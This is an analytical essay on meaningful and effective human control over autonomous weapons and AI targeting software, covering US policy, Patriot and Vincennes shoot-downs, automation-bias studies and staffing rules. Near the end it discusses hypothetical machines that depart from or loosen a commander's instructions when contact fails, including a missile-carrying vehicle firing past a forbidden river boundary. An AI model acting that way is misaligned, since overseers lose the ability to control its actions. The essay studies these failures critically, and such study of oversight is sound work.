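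Military trials since then have mostly measured how well machines plan. In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which people and software worked on the same simulated air-battle management problems. An Air Force general, Robert Claude, said that September that the software had produced ten plans in seconds while people took about 15 minutes to produce three, but that some of the software's plans were not workable. In a later round, the Air Force reported that 97 per cent of the best system's solutions were viable, against 48 per cent of those from people working without it. These figures support using the software, but they do not measure whether an officer reviewing its plans would have caught the 3 per cent that were not viable or rejected good ones.

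Medicine has better evidence on dividing work between people and AI. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose main screening results were published in 2025, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of AI. The software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings, and did not raise significantly more false alarms. The trial did not test the software alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists using AI did better than AI by itself. War is also a harder setting, because enemies disguise themselves and there is often no equivalent of the biopsy that usually confirms whether doctors were right.

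The premise may require more than a commander needs. Average accuracy counts every mistake equally, although some mistakes matter more to a commander than others. Suppose a machine judges 96 out of 100 targets correctly, but one of its four mistakes is an attack on its own side's headquarters. With an operator who can block its strikes, only 92 are judged correctly, but all eight mistakes are missed opportunities. By the measure that Vaccaro and colleagues used, the operator made things worse, yet any commander would keep the operator. The case for effective control therefore depends on which errors people prevent and which they add, and an average score does not show this.

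### Directive 3000.09

The United States was an early adopter of a formal policy on autonomous weapons. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats prefer much the same wording to "meaningful human control".

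The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people think it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the policy did not ban autonomous weapons and that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in it. In 2026, even a defense official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That might be true if being in the loop only meant deciding to launch the weapon, but in the usual sense it is wrong, since the directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that select their own targets.

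The directive's stated aim is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The 2012 definition of this term, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, covers damage to people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (an armed force's own orders on when to fire) and the commander's intent allow. A lawful strike on the wrong enemy vehicle would therefore count as an unintended engagement, while a deliberate attack on civilians would not, although other parts of the policy forbid such an attack by requiring users to obey the law. The definition covers both legal and operational matters, but it is mainly about whether the weapon does what its users want.

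Testers must show that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot get that input, so it would have to stop when it reached those limits. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what state the system is in, and switch its functions on and off.

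Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if a substantial change to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures takes it outside what the officials approved.

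Weapons exempt from this senior review include supervised defences that protect bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles. These defences would lose the exemption if their users meant them to select human targets. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, provided they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Because this exemption depends on intent, a weapon that could select its own targets may avoid the review if the Pentagon does not plan to use it that way, which makes the practice that Tan describes more significant. Such a weapon might then need a new approval but very little engineering to become fully autonomous.

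It is hard to tell how strict the review is. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that no weapon had been required to undergo it as of March 2019, and in 2023 the Pentagon would not discuss the process for any particular weapon. The lack of cases could mean that the review deterred developers, that the exemptions covered everything they wanted to build, or that the technology was not ready.

### The 2026 order to revise the directive

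On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year thereafter. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this put the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Tan described the update as still pending in late July. The rules set out above date from January 2023, and a new version could change any of them.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. A commander would want all of this for purely operational reasons. The memorandum also directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's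 knowledge and approval. This extends control to the supplier as well as the weapon, since operators' good judgement would be little use if their missiles stopped working in battle.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a defence bill approved by a Senate committee in June emphasises human judgment and responsibility, but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS reports that the bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would require it to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill does not explain what that judgment should involve. Senator Ruben Gallego shares the critics' fear that removing people from the decision will make wars easier to start. Senator Mike Rounds worries more that any policy will be out of date within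 six months.

The bill's rule on planning addresses a gap in the directive, which covers weapon systems but not separate software that helps people choose targets. The American military used such software heavily in its 2026 war with Iran. NOTUS cites reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the defence analyst Bryan Clark says planners used to ask software how to destroy a target they had already chosen, but now also ask it which targets are worth attacking and with what. Choosing targets is a large part of how a commander puts a purpose into action, so a missile could hit exactly what its operator selected and satisfy every test in the directive, yet be part of a plan the commander had barely considered.

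## What a timely and informed choice requires

A person can have final authority over a strike without being able to make a real choice about it. A real choice depends on the NATO team's six dimensions of control: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Boardman and McNeish treat all six as matters of degree, so a person may have plenty of one and almost none of another.

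### Freedom of choice

Freedom of choice is the extent to which users can take any course of action the circumstances allow. When software proposes a strike, an officer who can only approve it has no freedom of choice. An officer has a lot of freedom if they can also refuse or postpone the strike, pick a different weapon, or ask for another look at the target.

People lose this freedom directly when the software or their orders rule options out, for example if the screen has buttons for striking now and striking later but none for refusing. They can also lose it through the information they receive. If the software shows an enemy truck but crops out the clinic next to it, the officer can still refuse the strike but doesn't know there is a reason to.

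A unit's culture can have the same effect. If commanders praise officers for approving many targets and demand a written explanation only for refusals, most officers will learn to approve. Workload can also have this effect. An officer who receives five proposals an hour can look into each one, but with 200 an hour the officer has 18 seconds for each and will have to accept most as they stand. An inspector could find the missing button by looking at the screen, but would have to watch the unit at work to notice the pressure to approve.

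In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. Culture seems to have been a factor. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The Patriot crew could have held their fire, but their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

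### The ability to change what the system does

Users' influence over the system ranges from being able to redirect, restrain or stop it at any time to only being able to watch it. They can also influence it by setting limits in advance, so an officer who cannot contact a drone after launch may still have greatly influenced what it does.

A control can work and still be too crude. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience in air defence, describes how Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes differ. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the crew has few other ways to influence it.

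After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before any launch. In early April, radar interference produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found an American F-18, and the interceptor hit it, killing the pilot.

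### Time

A person with enough time can gather information, think and act before the system does. A person with too little may learn of the attack only when it is over. For a defensive weapon, a simple formula gives the time left for a human decision:

*t* = *d*/*v* − *m*

Here *d* is the distance to the incoming weapon, *v* is its speed, and *m* is the time the defences need to detect and intercept it. A missile 2 kilometres away at 300 metres per second will arrive in about 6.7 seconds. If detection and interception take 4 seconds, a person has about 2.7 seconds to decide. Someone already watching might press a button in that time, but could hardly check whether the alarm was correct.

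A drone 3 kilometres away, flying at 30 metres per second, will take 100 seconds to arrive. Subtracting the same 4 seconds leaves 96, which is enough time to study a camera image or make a radio call.

These figures overstate the time available, because they assume the defences can hit the missile at the moment it arrives. If they have to destroy it at least 500 metres away, the person loses another 1.7 seconds and has only one left. Better sensors can give the person more time, but they would have to detect the missile 4.2 kilometres away to allow ten seconds for a decision. Even with slow weapons, a larger attack leaves less time for each decision. If twenty drones arrive together and one operator has to assess them all, the 96 seconds shrink to less than five for each drone.

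Operators do not always use the time they have. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

### Understanding the situation

People's understanding of the situation can range from an accurate, current picture of who and what is in the area to a badly wrong picture that they do not know is wrong.

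The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. The system's criteria for such missiles were broad, covering many types from around the world, and the descending Tornado matched them. The aircraft's transponder did not reply, most likely because its power supply had failed without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

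A crew also needs to know how common real threats are. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Suppose the system recognised every enemy missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile. It would raise about ten false alarms and nine true ones. The software would correctly identify 99.975 per cent of friendly flights, yet any given alarm would be slightly more likely to be false than true. A crew trained to trust the system would have had little reason to suspect this.

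A crew can misjudge a situation even when its system has the right information. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air-defence system had recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but the crew concluded that it was a fighter descending to attack.

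The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* traces part of the error to an operator who matched the airliner with a military signal from an aircraft on the ground. An officer had a sailor check the flight schedule, but the sailor overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved a change of time zone. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a nearby American ship, the Sides, identified the aircraft as non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired.

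People still dispute the causes. The official investigation found that the crew had misread altitude and speed data, but the Pentagon also blamed Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. An admiral quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* argued that the captain could hardly have both protected the ship and cleared up every ambiguity in the time he had. Iran has maintained that the United States acted recklessly, and some analysts blame the captain's aggressiveness. Others point to the ship's computers, which had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received the wrong aircraft's altitude.

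If the admiral was right, the crew mainly needed more time. But if the confusion came from the track numbers, more time might not have helped, because the crew could have gone on checking the wrong aircraft.

### Understanding the system

At best, users know what state the system is in, where its information comes from, how reliable it is and why it recommends one thing over another, but at worst they see only an output. According to Hawley, the officer whose order led to the loss of the F-18 either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

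People who understand a system poorly find it hard to know how far to trust it, and those who trust it too much fall into automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine did not alert them, from errors of commission, in which they follow its bad directions. The Patriot crew made an error of commission when they shot down the Tornado. They launched the missile themselves, so there was a person in the loop, but that did not prevent the error.

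Kahn and colleagues argue that organisations can encourage or discourage this bias. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Aegis could also fire by itself, but the Navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft and taught them that the identification equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case of bias towards the human. The example is not very convincing, because the crew seem to have misread Aegis more than they distrusted it.

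Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* ranks automation bias first among the dangers of human-machine teams. But trusting a system too little can also be dangerous. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so in Hawley's view the restriction put Patriot out of action, though luckily no more missiles came.

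Supervisors also lose track of what is happening when the machine does nearly everything. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who have not been taking part are slower to notice a problem and to take over. Over time, they may also lose the skills they need.

Medicine offers some evidence of such a loss of skill. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign clinics at random, so something else may have caused part of the decline.

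The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control. Hawley agrees that crews should question the system, but doubts that more supervision will work without much better training, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. His doubts seem justified, since he reports that similar incidents still occur in tests when events don't go as scripted, even though the Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications.

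### Predicting what the system will do

Users who can predict a system well know how it will behave in different circumstances, including unusual ones, while users who can't predict it at all are surprised by everything it does. Predicting a system's behavior is different from understanding its current state. A Patriot operator could know which mode the battery was in without foreseeing that radar interference would make the system detect a missile that wasn't there. Gunners can use firing tables to predict roughly where shells will land, even if they know little about the physics.

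This ability matters most when people set limits in advance. An officer who decides in the morning where a weapon may operate that afternoon has hours to think instead of seconds, but understands the situation less well, because the decision relies on a forecast of both the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings.

### Experiments on following advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones. After practising five times with feedback, participants made ten identifications from partly or fully obscured images, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or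 still in testing.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners tend to avoid AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and people with a lot strike a better balance.

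The rates alone do not establish this, because changing an answer is not always a sign of bias. Someone who changes a wrong answer after good advice has used the software well. The most knowledgeable people also changed their answers less often than the beginners, who supposedly avoided AI.

The results on accuracy are better evidence. The researchers compared changes that corrected a mistake with changes that made a right answer wrong. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of corrections rose with their background in AI, from about 50 per cent, where following the software did as much harm as good, to nearly 70 per cent.

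These results may not apply well to trained crews. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, and professionals would presumably start with more skill. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got all five practice rounds right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with just over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

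In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues used a simulated drone mission to test whether people would follow worthless advice. Participants looked at images, judged whether they showed enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot then disagreed at random. Participants had no way of knowing that the advice was random, and they reversed their decisions in most of these cases. Their initial judgements had been better than the robot's, so their performance fell substantially.

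Training in AI may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, while doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 85 per cent. Not all of this gap was automation bias, because the doctors given errors also missed out on good advice in those three cases. The trial had no group working without AI, which would have shown how much harm the errors did.

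Horowitz (2026), writing about nuclear weapons, expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. That seems plausible if their experience includes the system's failures. But Hawley writes that Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War made the US Army complacent and led to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. Crews who see only successes may become more biased with experience.

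### Nominal control and the moral crumple zone

A severe shortage in just one dimension can be enough to make human control nominal. Officers have only nominal control if they cannot stop the weapon, even with a perfect picture of the battlefield, or if they can stop it but do not know when they should.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program used in Gaza that reportedly marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said they knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

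If that account is accurate, the check could catch a mistake only when the program had marked a woman, so it would miss every male civilian marked as a target. The officer also did not have to decide before an approaching missile hit. Checking sixty targets at that pace would take twenty minutes, so the officer could perhaps have spent longer on each one if commanders had wanted it.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to check independently that each target met the definitions in international law. The military was mainly describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did, so both accounts could be true. However, a few anonymous officers' accounts are not enough to establish how common the practice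 was.

Nominal control can also put the blame on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

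One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much cooling water, when there was too little. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which remained full. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but the designers had given them misleading information, and managers had ignored earlier problems with the plant's filters.

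The officer in the F-18 incident is harder to judge. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought he had enough information to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board was judging in hindsight. The officer gave the order, and he may have had a chance to abort the missile. But the Army had trained its crews to trust the system and had kept the batteries in automatic mode. If he deserved some blame, the people who made those choices did too.

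Blaming an operator does not always create a moral crumple zone. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that leaks from the Vincennes investigation blamed the crew and not Aegis. The data Aegis recorded were correct, and the crew had some power to check them. The official file, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), also includes an instruction to withdraw an administrative censure. Whether the crew served as a crumple zone depends on how much the displays, the track numbers and the shortage of time limited what they could realistically do.

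### How much is enough

The legal, ethical and operational reasons for control all require some of each dimension, but the amounts can differ. Suppose a small boat is 3 kilometres from a warship and approaching at 30 metres per second. As with the drone, the captain has 96 seconds to decide. Operationally, the captain may only need to check that the boat is not friendly, which takes ten seconds. The law also protects civilians, so the captain should try to find out whether the boat is civilian. Sending a radio warning and waiting for a reply might take another 60 seconds. Someone who believes that a human should decide on each death would also want the captain to think about the people on board, even after establishing that they are enemies.

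If the crew first notices the boat at 1.5 kilometres, the captain has only 46 seconds, which is enough time to check for friendly boats but not to wait for the reply. The law requires only feasible precautions, so the captain would not have to wait until the boat hit the ship. But a captain who could easily have arranged to detect boats sooner would have a weaker excuse for knowing so little.

The operational threshold for an informed choice is sometimes higher than the legal or ethical one. An enemy radar on an uninhabited island may plainly be a lawful target, but the commander may still need to know whether friendly commandos are about to capture it, or whether the intelligence gathered from its signals is worth more than destroying it.

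How free the operator's choice must be also depends on the reason for human involvement. Operationally, it may be enough that the operator can stop the weapon when it has picked the wrong target. The law requires that somebody be able to call off an attack that has become unlawful. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument for restraint requires that the operator also be free to spare a lawful target whose destruction would help the army.

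## Where the aims support each other and where they conflict

Boardman and Butcher warned that an armed force can do harm by pursuing either meaningful or effective control at the expense of the other. But the same act of control often serves both aims, and some apparent conflicts between them result from staff shortages.

### Four cases

| | Effective | Not effective |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaningful** | An officer notices in time that a "rocket launcher" is a crane lorry | An officer has to approve every shot at incoming missiles, and the approval comes too late (meaningful only in form) |
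| **Not meaningful** | Officers approve hundreds of proposed targets, checking only for friendly troops | A supervisor watches forty drones on a screen and cannot tell what they are doing |

In the first case, software reports a rocket launcher on a road near a village. An officer has four minutes to look at the video and sees a lorry and men in orange vests repairing a power line. Calling off the strike spares the men, as the law requires, and saves a missile. It also keeps the search for the real launcher going, whereas a false report of success would have ended it. The two aims coincide here partly by luck. If the vehicle had been an inflatable decoy, the officer would have saved a missile but no civilians. If the weapon had been a drone worth a few hundred dollars, the army would have lost little by hitting the lorry.

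Suppose a headquarters that used to examine ten targets a day now approves 300 that software proposes, at 20 seconds each. That is long enough for an officer to check a map for friendly troops, which prevents three strikes a day on them. The check is effective control because the software does not have the latest patrol reports. But nobody checks whether the man in the house is a fighter, or whether his family is at home. If the software is wrong about one target in ten, roughly 30 strikes a day hit the wrong people, while a commander who counts only correct hits sees them rise from ten to about 270. Without the map check, the officers would be just as busy but would add nothing, and their control would not even be effective.

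In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, imagines a case of the opposite kind, in which the United States has only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. If getting an officer's required approval takes 60 seconds, the defenders may have no time for a second shot. Michael adds that the operator might not be able to identify the target by eye, so the approval would involve little judgement. It would also add little legal protection, since a missile carries no civilians. The legal danger is that the system mistakes something else for a missile, and officers can guard against that better by checking what else is flying before they switch on the automatic mode.

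Even fully meaningful control can lead to military losses. Suppose a real launcher parks beside a block of flats. An officer with a clear picture and plenty of time judges that an attack would kill far too many residents, and waits for the launcher to move. Before it moves, it fires and kills some of the officer's own side. The law required the officer to wait, and no better procedure would have prevented those deaths.

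A person supervising forty drones might see only an icon for each, labelled "searching" or "attacking", and have a stop button but no way to tell when to press it. Such supervision protects neither civilians nor friendly troops, and it may make things worse, because the enemy can use its radio traffic to find the headquarters. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, writes that finding a place for people in or on the loop gives us some comfort that humans are accountable in the end. That comfort would be false here, and it might lead an army to relax limits on the area and time of the drones' operation that would have done more good than the supervision.

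More staff can sometimes remove the conflict between law and output. If the officers at the headquarters spent five minutes on each of the 300 targets, the work would take 25 hours a day instead of less than two. Four officers on eight-hour shifts could do it. That is a small number for a headquarters that destroys 270 targets a day, which suggests that the conflict there resulted mostly from a decision about staffing.

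### What supervision costs

Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with rescue robots, proposed a rule for the size of a safe team:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

A payload is whatever the vehicle carries to do its job, such as a camera or a warhead. One drone with one payload therefore needs three people: one to fly it, one to work the payload and one to look after the safety of the whole team. Under the rule, *n* such drones need 2*n* + 1 people, so a hundred need 201. As the number of drones grows, the number of people per drone falls from three towards two but always stays above two. An army that followed the rule could not use drones to make up for a shortage of soldiers.

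Murphy and Burke drew on a review of real urban search and rescue teams, which steer robots through collapsed buildings, and looked at what each team member has to pay attention to. Someone steering around broken concrete may miss a survivor's hand at the edge of the picture. The rule is a cautious starting point for a robot doing an unfamiliar job, and their method helps designers work out which roles they can safely merge or hand to the machine. A drone that flies itself may therefore not need a pilot.

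Other research has found that smaller teams can work. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz measured how long people needed to understand a self-driving ground robot's situation and to step in, and concluded that one operator could control two such robots in both desert and woodland. Ukrainian units that used Swarmer's software typically sent out three drones. If each carried one payload, the rule would have called for seven people, but one unit reported needing three.

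The rule fits swarms badly. If a swarm's behaviour comes from how its members react to one another, 201 people who each watched one part of it might all miss the pattern. Staffing for a swarm should depend more on how many decisions people have to make. Suppose each of 100 drones finds a possible target every ten minutes, and an officer needs a minute to judge whether it is lawful. That is 100 minutes of work every ten minutes, which would keep ten officers constantly busy. If they only had to check that each target was not friendly, which might take six seconds, one officer could do it.

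The right number of people therefore depends on why the army wants them. *Considerations in Determining Human-Robot Ratio* (2020) says that greater autonomy may let each person handle more robots, but that researchers can calculate the ratio from either human performance or mission performance. A test that measured only the swarm's success in destroying enemy vehicles might well favour one officer over ten.

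### A jammed link

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack, and then dives on it. Suppose an army sends one to look for rocket launchers in a valley. An operator is supposed to study the video and approve each target. Twenty minutes into the flight the enemy jams the radio link, and the weapon has enough fuel for another hour. Someone must have decided beforehand what it will do next. There are at least four possibilities:

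- It gives up and crashes on empty ground.
- It leaves the jammed area and tries to regain contact.
- It attacks only if the operator had already approved a particular launcher.
- It goes on choosing targets by itself, within limits set before launch.

Giving up is the safest choice legally and ethically, but an enemy who learned of it could defeat every such weapon with a jammer. Trying to regain contact uses only fuel if the jamming is local. Attacking an approved launcher preserves most of the operator's control, since a person chose that launcher and has lost only the chance to change their mind. In the fourth case, the munition becomes an autonomous weapon system when the link fails. An army that allows this needs to review and test it as one beforehand, even if it expects an operator to approve every strike.

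Whether the munition could lawfully continue depends on how long the commander's last assessment remains valid. The nearest civilians cannot arrive sooner than their distance from the valley divided by their top speed. Refugees 10 kilometres away who can drive at 40 kilometres an hour would need at least 15 minutes, so the commander might set the munition to search for ten minutes after losing contact and then crash. If the refugees were only 2 kilometres away, they could arrive in three minutes, and the munition should probably abort as soon as it loses contact. In an empty desert, it might search until it runs out of fuel.

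A commander who cared only about friendly troops would make the same calculation for the nearest patrol. If the patrol was 20 kilometres away and drove at the same speed, the munition could safely search for targets for up to 30 minutes, twice the limit for protecting the refugees. When the patrol is closer than the refugees, the operational limit is stricter. An army can satisfy both aims by using the shorter limit.

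No time limit would satisfy someone who believes that a person should decide on each death, because the launchers have crews. They could accept attacks only on launchers the operator had already approved. Even an approved attack would be hard to reconcile with Shany and Shereshevsky's argument for restraint, because the operator can no longer spare the crew during jamming. Jamming therefore creates a lasting conflict between performance and ethics, but much less of a conflict between performance and law.

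A live link is a poor foundation for legal control. If the operator's approval is the only safeguard, the enemy can remove it by cutting the link, whereas limits on when and where the weapon may operate still apply if the link fails.

### Command instead of control

Some writers think the word "control" is part of the problem. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, asks how a commander can be responsible for a weapon that acts too fast to follow or is out of contact for weeks. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. It would set out the missions a system may carry out, the conditions it works in, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. Commanders would prepare by watching simulations, slowed down for fast weapons and sped up for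 slow ones.

Devitt acknowledges a good deal of evidence that care directives, the medical precedent, fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations cover enough possibilities. War is no easier to foresee, but Devitt points out that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they can plan for, and that the machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

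Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and want to replace the language of control altogether. They rely on "mission command", a philosophy common in Western armies, in which a commander explains what a mission should achieve and why, and subordinates work out how. In Australian doctrine, command includes responsibility and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over part of what others do. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. They argue that such oversight sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy useful and depends on radio links the enemy can disrupt.

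A fictional robot vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital illustrates the proposal. The commander tells it to favour concealment over speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's report does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once contact returns.

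This seems sensible for an ambulance. But suppose the vehicle carries missiles, and the commander has told it not to attack anything beyond a river without approval. It detects a launcher on the far side, its request for approval doesn't get through, and it fires because its mission is to destroy launchers. The commander may have chosen the river because there is a town behind it. If so, the limit was part of the legal assessment, and the weapon has overridden it when nobody could object. Hepworth and colleagues do say that machines should act within certified bounds, but in their example a machine loosens a commander's instructions to serve the commander's intent. Under Devitt's proposal, the machine could not depart from what the commander had authorised.

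Mission command also relies on qualities that machines lack. Proponents of extending it to machines accept that mutual trust does not apply to them, although a commander can have confidence in a machine. A human subordinate has legal duties and can face a court martial for ignoring them. Because a machine cannot be punished in this way, a commander who gives it the freedom a lieutenant would have takes on more responsibility. The same proponents want to ensure accountability at the level of the whole military unit, which might make it harder to identify who should answer for a strike.

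They also criticize only a narrow version of control. The ICRC, the British Ministry of Defence and Roff all accept that people can exercise at least some control through limits they set beforehand. The word "command" does have advantages, because soldiers already understand it and it reminds them that someone remains responsible after the radio fails. Adding it would be useful if armies kept the word "control" for the limits that a machine may never cross, however it interprets the commander's intent.

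### What happens as AI improves

Some reasons for human involvement will weaken as AI gets better. People are useful for catching a machine's mistakes only if they stop enough wrong strikes to make up for the right ones they block. We can write this as

*c* × *e* × *W* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *B*

Here *e* is the share of the machine's proposed strikes that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong strikes that a person stops, and *f* is the share of correct strikes that the person stops. *W* is the harm from a wrong strike, and *B* is the harm from blocking a correct one.

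Suppose a person stops half of the wrong strikes a machine proposes and 2 per cent of the correct ones. If 10 per cent of the machine's proposals are wrong, the person stops 50 wrong strikes and 18 correct ones in every thousand. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the person stops five wrong strikes and about 20 correct ones. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the person's involvement is a net benefit only when the machine's error rate is above about 3.8 per cent. If a wrong strike is ten times as serious as a blocked correct one, the threshold falls to about 0.4 per cent.

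The same formula applies to ethical concern about results, but usually with a higher *W*. A commander may give little military weight to the death of a civilian far behind enemy lines, while someone who cares about civilians for their own sake will give it more. The two could therefore agree on how accurate the machine is and still disagree about whether to keep the operator. Both would accept removing the operator if the machine were good enough.

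Better machine performance would not persuade someone who objects to a machine deciding to kill, because that objection does not depend on mistakes. But as the machine improves, keeping a human operator may lead to more deaths that the machine alone would have avoided, and this person would have to justify them. The effect on the legal reasons depends on which interpretation of the law is right. If the law requires people to make certain judgements, better machines will not remove that requirement, but if it is concerned only with whether attacks comply, good performance could relax the requirement for human involvement.

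The operational reasons would decline less smoothly in practice than in the formula. People check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right, so *c* may fall along with *e*, and the case for an operator could collapse sooner than the formula suggests. But an enemy who finds a new way to fool the machine can suddenly raise *e* again. An army might sensibly remove its operators in quiet periods and bring them back when the enemy changes tactics, but only if the operators have kept their skills.

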